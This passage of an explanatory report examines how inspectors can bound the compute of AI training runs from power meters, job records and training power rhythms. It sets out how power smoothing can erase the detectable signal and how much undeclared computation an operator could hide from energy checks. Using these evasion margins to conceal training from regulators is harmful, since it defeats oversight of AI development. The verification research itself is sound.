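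Batteries can smooth power without this waste, though charging them loses some energy. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype that stores energy at the rack when the GPUs' power falls and releases it when their power rises. Every meter upstream of the rack then records a gradually changing load.

The detector would still work under weak smoothing. In the simulations, a filter that removed half of the ripple around one frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. A filter that removed 90% to 100% of the ripple around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced the rate to between 45% and 63%. Smoothing that removes the pulses at every frequency, as Meta's did, could leave nothing to detect.

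If a battery smooths the power draw, an inspector can put a meter between the battery and the servers, or measure the power flowing in and out of the battery, which follows the training's rhythm. Neither measurement helps if the GPUs themselves keep drawing power during pauses in training, because their draw is then steady at any external meter. A missing rhythm is therefore weak evidence that no training took place.

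### Can the ripple show the run's size?

Since the ripple grows with the number of GPUs, it might seem to reveal how large a run is. The calculation requires one more number, the fraction d by which the run's power falls in each cycle:

Run's power while computing = ripple ÷ d

Suppose a meter on the IT equipment of the 50 MW facility shows a 6 MW ripple between the high and low phases. The run draws 20 MW while computing if its power falls by 30% in the low phase, or 12 MW if it falls by 50%. The next table extends these figures to 90 days at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, assuming that computing takes up 70% of each cycle.

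| Fall in power | Power while computing | Average power | Computation in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 MW | 28.2 MW | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30% | 20 MW | 18.2 MW | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 12 MW | 10.2 MW | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 80% | 7.5 MW | 5.7 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest of the four runs is five times the size of the smallest, but all four would fit within the facility's average IT power of 41.7 MW, so the facility total can't rule any of them out.

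Published figures for the fall in power vary about as widely. Ko and Zhu use 30%. Jensen and colleagues put it at 80% for an H100 and suggest that a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 MW to 7 MW. The 80% covers only the GPUs. If they account for 71% of a server's power and everything else stays constant, the server's power falls by about 57%. The fall also depends on how well the developer overlaps communication with computation, so a software update could halve the ripple without changing the size of the run much.

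The strength of the rhythm at its main frequency, which the detector uses, adds another unknown. If power switches abruptly between two levels and computing takes up a fraction r of each cycle, the strength at that frequency is

(2 ÷ π) × ripple × sin(πr)

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a power ripple of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s. When computing takes up 80% of each cycle, the ripple's strength at its main frequency is 24.9 MW. At 55%, the same ripple would have a strength of about 42 MW at that frequency. An inspector who didn't know the share of the cycle spent computing could mistake a change in that share for a change in the size of the ripple.

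The ripples from several runs can also combine into one. Two runs with the same cadence and 6 MW ripples would produce a 12 MW ripple if they rose and fell together, and almost none if one rose while the other fell. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds to reduce the swings in total power. Le Roux Tardif's simulations suggest that jobs under a shared power limit could also synchronize on their own under some conditions. Sixteen such jobs with 1 MW ripples would produce a 16 MW ripple if synchronized, compared with about 4 MW if independent.

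The ripple does set a minimum for the load's power, because power can't fall by more than 100%. If one run caused the whole 6 MW ripple, it drew at least 6 MW while computing, and averaged at least 4.2 MW if it computed for 70% of each cycle. Over 90 days, an average of 4.2 MW corresponds to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. But the inspector would have to know that the load was training, that it was a single run and that it continued for all 90 days, none of which can be determined from the meter reading.

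Detecting the rhythm therefore shows that training is probably present, but not how much energy one run used. Measuring total energy is a separate task, and another paper by Kimpson and colleagues examines how tightly that measurement can bound the amount of computation. The rhythm is more useful for working out when a run took place. If it stops and later returns, the run has probably halted and restarted, and the inspector can estimate how much power the run was drawing from the fall in average power when the rhythm stopped.

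## How does each unknown change the compute bound?

An inspector can seldom measure a shared run's energy directly. Submeters, job records and changes in power mostly put limits on the other load, which is everything else behind the meter. Subtracting those limits from the IT energy gives a range for the run:

Least run energy = IT energy − largest possible other load

Most run energy = IT energy − smallest possible other load

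Multiplying the run's minimum and maximum possible energy by the conversion rate gives lower and upper bounds on its computation. With only a facility meter, the other loads could account for anywhere from none to all of the IT energy, so the lower bound is zero.

The floor and the ceiling need different evidence. An inspector has to prove that some of the energy went to other work to lower the ceiling, and can do this even if the rest stays unexplained. For example, a separate meter on one hall of chatbot servers lowers the ceiling by that hall's energy. Raising the floor requires showing that other work can't have used more than a certain amount, so the inspector has to know something about every machine behind the meter. Any group of servers whose work is unknown lowers the floor by all the energy it used.

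The "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe needs only an upper bound on compute, because the operator wants to show that too little capacity was left for a prohibited run. An inspector who suspects a developer of under-reporting needs a lower bound.

### Why small runs are harder to measure

Let E be the IT energy and s the run share, so the run used sE and the other load used (1 − s)E. If the inspector's estimate of the other load is wrong by 20%, it is wrong by 0.2 × (1 − s)E joules. Subtraction passes those joules on to the run in full. Dividing them by the run's own energy gives the general rule:

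Relative error in the run = (1 − s)/s × relative error in the other load

An error in the IT energy also passes to the run in full, so its relative size grows by a factor of 1/s.

| Run share | Error in the run if the other load is wrong by 20% | Error in the run if the IT energy is wrong by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 380% | 20% |

When a run uses most of the metered energy, a rough guess about the other load is good enough. If the run uses only 5%, about the share of OpenAI's total compute that may have gone to final runs in 2025, the error in that guess would be almost four times the run's own energy. The lower bound would then be zero and the estimate useless.

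The last column matters most when the inspector has only a facility meter, because the IT energy estimate then depends on the PUE. Using a PUE of 1.25 when the true value is 1.2 makes that estimate 4% too low. For a run that used 20% of the IT energy, the run's estimate would then be 20% too low after the other loads are subtracted.

An inspector can avoid this growth in errors by adding up the energy used by the run's own machines. If those readings are accurate to within 10%, so is the estimate of the run's energy, whatever its share of the data center's total. If the energy of the other loads is known to within 20%, subtracting it from the total is more accurate only when the run's share is above two-thirds. The inspector should use both methods when they are available, since they can fail for different reasons.

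### Solving the 50 MW example

The facility in the running example averaged 50 MW for 90 days, which left 90 GWh of IT energy at a PUE of 1.2. At 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, each gigawatt-hour allows 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the inspector obtains four pieces of evidence, one after another:

| Evidence | Other load | Run energy | Run's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility meter and PUE | 0 to 90 GWh | 0 to 90 GWh | 0 to 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
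| Tenant submeter reads 54 GWh | 36 to 90 GWh | 0 to 54 GWh | 0 to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Proof that at least 10 GWh of the tenant's energy went elsewhere | 46 to 90 GWh | 0 to 44 GWh | 0 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Job records assign 30 to 36 GWh to the run | 54 to 60 GWh | 30 to 36 GWh | 3.2 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The submeter sits close to the racks, so its 54 GWh is all IT energy, but it leaves the floor at zero.

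Proving that a further 10 GWh went elsewhere is harder, because the same GPUs can train a model or answer queries. One option is to physically limit the machines' connections. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text of queries and answers but not the gradients exchanged in a large training run, so the group can't efficiently take part in such a run. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology. If machines behind such links used 10 GWh, the inspector could subtract it from the ceiling. However, a training run could still use these machines to generate answers for reinforcement learning, so the inspector would also need to know who had sent the queries.

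The job records in the last step assign 30 GWh to the run and 18 GWh to other jobs, leaving 6 GWh unexplained. The floor for the run is 30 GWh, which excludes the unexplained energy, and the ceiling is 36 GWh, which includes all of it. The midpoint is 33 GWh, with an error of 3 GWh, or 9%. The error rule gives the same percentage. The run's share of the load behind the submeter is 61%, and the other load is 21 GWh ± 14%, so the error in the run's energy is 0.39/0.61 × 14%, or 9%.

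### Testing a claim of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the developer reports 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have taken 18.5 GWh at this rate. The first three ranges are all consistent with that compute figure. Lowering the ceiling from 9.7 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ halves the range but doesn't test the claim, because a ceiling can only rule out claims above it. Only the job records contradict the claim, because they raise the floor above 2 × 10²⁵.

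The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a run reported at 2 × 10²⁵ could be as large as 2.6 × 10²⁵ and still be within the accepted error. The floor of 3.2 × 10²⁵ is also above that upper limit.

However, the refutation holds only if the conversion rate is right. If the run used 30 GWh and performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its chips averaged 1.85 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, or 18.5% of peak speed at the same power. That is just below the 20% to 60% typical of language model training. At 20%, the lower bound falls to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the reported figure but within the Commission's margin. Across rates from 20% to 60%, the run's compute could be anywhere from 2.2 to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the job records establish the run's energy to within 9%, the conversion rate is by far the larger unknown, so the inspector would learn more from the run's actual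 utilization than from another meter.

Estimates made in good faith can also differ by this much. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, where one estimate in each pair was based on hardware use and the other on the arithmetic the model requires. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, with an uncertainty of 0.68 either way. The floor in the example is 1.6 times the claim. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to explain that gap but would have trouble proving deception from it.

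Erben and colleagues suggest asking the cloud company for data, to avoid relying on the developer's own records. The cloud company already collects much of the relevant data for billing and performance monitoring. They see two obstacles. First, the cloud company and the developer may be closely linked or even the same company. Second, about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would need help from other governments or legal powers that reach abroad.

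### What each kind of evidence does

| Evidence | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant submeter | Falls to the tenant's energy | No change |
| Energy of machines without a job | Falls by the measured amount | No change unless the rest of the other load has an upper limit |
| Pauses inside the run | Falls only if the conversion rate excludes pauses | Falls on the same condition |
| Failed and cancelled jobs | Falls by work that the final model doesn't contain, if the law excludes it | Falls by any such work the floor had included |
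| Job records | Falls by the energy of verified other jobs | Rises to the energy the records assign to the run |
| Disaggregation | Falls if the other load is known to have stayed below some level of change | Rises on the same condition |
| Detection of a training rhythm | No change | Above zero, by an unknown amount |

The inspector needs a measurement from the site itself before deducting energy for idle machines. Lei and colleagues found that unused GPUs took 7% of the GPU energy on an academic cluster, and 7% of the tenant's 54 GWh would be 3.8 GWh. But a typical share on one cluster may be higher than the share on another. If this developer kept nearly every machine busy, deducting 3.8 GWh would put the compute ceiling about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP too low.

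Disaggregation can move both limits without job records for every machine. If the tenant's meter fell by 12 MW at each halt, as in the earlier example, the run drew about 15.7 MW. At steady power, it would have used 34 GWh over 90 days. Allowing for changes in the other load, the inspector might set the range at 32 to 38 GWh. The job records gave a range of 30 to 36 GWh. If both ranges are correct, the run used 32 to 36 GWh, which corresponds to 3.5 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If two such ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them would be false.

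Detecting a training rhythm can help the inspector date the run, but it doesn't give a quantity of energy to subtract. If other evidence confirmed that the run lasted only 60 of the 90 days, and the tenant's power was steady throughout, the energy ceiling behind the submeter would fall from 54 to 36 GWh. The absence of a rhythm on the other 30 days would not be enough to prove those dates.

### When deducting failed jobs is an error

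A job that the scheduler lists as failed may have produced most of the final model. Suppose a run used 30 GWh, with 17 GWh in failed or cancelled jobs and 13 GWh in completed ones. Deducting the 17 GWh would give a floor of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the developer's claim of 2 × 10²⁵. But if each job continued from its predecessor's checkpoint and the run repeated only 2% of its training, the correct deduction would be 0.6 GWh. The floor would then be about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the developer's claim.

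*PHOENIX* (2026), which describes a system for replacing failed machines during training, gives an example of how failures can destroy little work. It uses failure rates from Meta to generate realistic failure times for a job of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 5,000. Two failures occur, 18 and 2,366 steps after the latest checkpoint, so an ordinary restart would repeat 2,384 steps, or 2.4% of the job. With the hot-swapping system, the job returns to its original progress about 30 seconds after each failure, so there would be almost nothing to deduct for repeated work.

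The number of failed jobs doesn't show how much training they did either. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs during the training of a model with 102 billion parameters. The operators recorded 224 training sessions on multiple servers in 73 days. In 12 cases, software retried a session automatically, making 73 attempts, typically 11 minutes apart. Only a third of these series succeeded. An attempt that fails within minutes and a session that trains for a week before a fault could both be recorded as failures by the scheduler, but the first probably does almost no training, while the second may contribute a large part of the model.

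Whether discarded work should count also depends on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues propose counting computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would exclude failed experiments and abandoned branches of a run. Their test would probably also exclude steps that a crash erased.

The European Commission counts the synthetic samples that a developer rejects while selecting private training data, but not a failed experiment in generating such data if the developer discards all the results. Two jobs could therefore use the same energy and discard most or all of their output, but only the failed experiment's energy would be deductible.

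Under the EU's rule, an inspector should deduct a failed job's energy only after confirming that no later job used its checkpoints or data. Until then, it is safer to include the energy in the ceiling and leave it out of the floor. A range that is too wide is less harmful than a ceiling that is too low, which could lead the inspector to clear a developer that had broken the limit.

### A bound for operators who may be hiding work

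A single conversion rate is reasonable for an honest developer, but an operator can influence how much energy its chips use per operation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from an inspector who knows only a machine's total energy use and the declared work. They assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place.

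They express the answer as a fraction, β, of the machine's capacity. Capacity here means the operations the machine could perform in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. The available energy sets one limit:

Energy limit = u × (R − r)/q + ΔE₀/(q × C)

The table explains the terms and gives the values Kimpson and colleagues used for an Nvidia A100. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

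| Term | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| u | Declared work as a fraction of capacity | 0.42 in the worst case |
| R | Highest energy per declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
| r | Lowest energy per declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
| q | Lowest energy that one additional operation costs | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔE₀ | Highest minus lowest possible overhead energy | 41.2 W × length of the period |
| C | Capacity in the declared 16-bit format | 312 trillion operations per second × length of the period |

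The first term of the formula comes from uncertainty about the declared work. The inspector doesn't know whether each declared operation used R or r of energy, so any total up to the higher figure is consistent with an honest declaration. If the operations used r, the difference could have powered other operations at q each. The term grows with u because more declared work makes this difference larger.

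The second part treats overhead the same way. With no declared work running, the A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 W, depending on its state. Kimpson and colleagues allowed a further 5% at each end for measurement error, which gives the 41.2 W range. An inspector who assumed the highest overhead when the true value was the lowest would leave 41.2 W unaccounted for.

Undeclared work also needs time on the machine, which sets a second limit:

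Capacity limit = (1 − u) × γ

Here γ is the peak speed of the undeclared work's number format divided by that of the declared format. The A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2 when the undeclared work uses 8-bit integers and the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. A machine fully occupied with declared work can't run undeclared work, no matter how uncertain its energy use is.

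β is the smaller of the two limits. The energy limit rises with u and the capacity limit falls, so the worst case is the point where they meet. At u = 0.42, the energy limit is 0.90 for the declared work plus 0.26 for the overhead, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2. Both come to 1.16. A power meter and a check of the declared format therefore can't rule out undeclared computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared-format capacity. The figure can exceed one because it counts faster 8-bit operations against a capacity measured in 16-bit operations. If the undeclared work also had to use 16 bits, as Kimpson and colleagues think likely for training a leading model, the worst case would be 0.66.

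To find R and r, they timed and measured matrix multiplications, whose operation counts are known exactly. Across 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use, energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, the data values for a factor of 1.9 and the location of the data in memory for only 4%. The table's range is only twofold because checking the declared format removes the largest source of uncertainty.

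The figure of 1.16 may be too high, because it combines the most unfavorable value of every term, and perhaps no real sequence of work can reach all of them at once. In tests, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity passed the energy check, and Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the true worst case for the A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16. But 1.16 may also be too low, because they couldn't change the GPU's clock speed, and running at different speeds and voltages might widen the range from r to R or reduce q.

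### Marginal and average energy per operation

An additional operation uses less energy than the average per operation, because the machine's baseline power doesn't depend on how many operations it performs. Suppose a GPU draws 100 W when idle and 400 W while performing 300 trillion operations per second. Dividing its total power by its speed gives an average of 1.33 pJ per operation. But the work added only 300 W, so the marginal energy is 1 pJ per operation.

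To measure the marginal figure, Kimpson and colleagues held a ten-second period and a block of 16-bit work fixed and varied the number of additional operations. Total energy rose linearly, with a slope of 0.53 pJ per additional 8-bit operation and 0.77 pJ per additional 16-bit operation. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given results 0.26 and 0.39 pJ higher, because it also attributes baseline energy to the additional operations. For q they used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the 8-bit measurement's confidence range.

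The average figure is right for a whole training run, because the run's total energy includes the baseline power of its own machines. The illustrative rate of 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule is an average, equal to about 3.3 pJ per operation for a complete H100 server. The marginal figure is right for unexplained energy on machines whose baseline power the inspector has already counted.

The 6 GWh that the job records left unexplained could be such a case if servers listed as idle were in fact training. The records already include those servers' idle power, so the 6 GWh would all be additional energy. An idle H100 server draws about 23% of its training power, so training adds the other 77%. If the server works at 30% of peak speed, each additional joule yields 3.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, compared with an average of 3 × 10¹¹ per joule. The unexplained energy would then allow 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put the ceiling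 at 4.1 × 10²⁵, compared with 3.9 × 10²⁵ at the average rate. The difference is small here, but the average rate sets the ceiling too low, so an inspector looking for hidden work could miss some.

### How additional information lowers the bound

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated the bound for inspectors who have more information or make more restrictive assumptions. Each row below adds one condition to those above it.

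| Additional condition | Worst case, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The inspector repeats the declared work and measures its energy per operation | 0.34 |
| Each undeclared operation costs at least as much as in a measured language model layer | 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout, which narrows the possible overhead | 0.059 |

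Repeating the declared work nearly removes the difference between R and r, but some remains because the inspector's hardware isn't identical to the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, after finding that measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%. With GPUs from different manufacturers, the difference might be 0.2 pJ, which would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

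The inspector also needs to know the clock speed at which the operator ran the work for this step, since a faster clock usually means a higher voltage and more energy per operation. Without that information, repeating the work lowers the bound only to about 1. There is no deployable way to check the clock speed yet. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed from the GPU's electromagnetic emissions.

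The third row depends on the kind of work the operator might hide. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from artificial operations that compute nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of a real language model on real text, the marginal energy was 2.5 to 3.2 pJ per operation, depending on the layer's configuration. At 2.53 pJ, the same unexplained energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations. They tested only two configurations and don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

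In the last row, about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059 comes from uncertain overhead. Even when the GPU was in use, its overhead could vary by 31.3 W, and an inspector can't narrow that range by checking the declared work. A trusted measurement of the overhead at the site would leave only the meter's error and halve the bound to 0.030.

Even these small fractions can represent a lot of compute at a large facility. If H100 servers used all 90 GWh of IT energy in the example, they could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed. A fraction of 0.059 would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the EU's threshold. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the measurements come from A100s and the formula is for a single machine.

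### From one machine to a shared facility

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to several machines, and they leave that calculation as an open question. Each machine has its own capacity, so the amount of work that could stay hidden depends on how the operator divides the declared work among them. A facility meter would also record the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which the A100's built-in counter leaves out, so the range of possible overhead would be wider.

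A simple extension, which is not in their paper, is to treat shared loads as further overhead. From the run's point of view, a neighbor's servers are like a fan or a pump, since they add energy to the meter reading without performing any of the declared work. The range of possible overhead then becomes

Total ΔE₀ = ΔE₀ of the run's machines + (largest other load − smallest other load)

The formula includes only the uncertainty in the other load. A 20 MW load measured by an accurate submeter adds almost no uncertainty, while a 2 MW load that might have been 1 MW adds 1 MW.

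Suppose 10,000 identical A100s share a meter with other equipment whose average power the inspector knows only to within a 1 MW range. That range equals 100 W per GPU, more than three times the 31.3 W of uncertain overhead in the GPU itself. If every GPU did the same amount of declared work, the most favorable bound would rise from 0.059 to 0.18, and the least favorable from 1.16 to 1.46. With all the other conditions in place, uncertainty about the shared loads would be the largest part of the bound, and a submeter would reduce the bound more than any further measurement of the GPUs.

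This extension still assumes that the operator spreads the declared work evenly, an assumption Kimpson and colleagues were unwilling to make. It also counts only the capacity of the run's own machines. If the neighboring servers have GPUs too, part of the undeclared work could run on them under another name, so the inspector would have to count their capacity as well.
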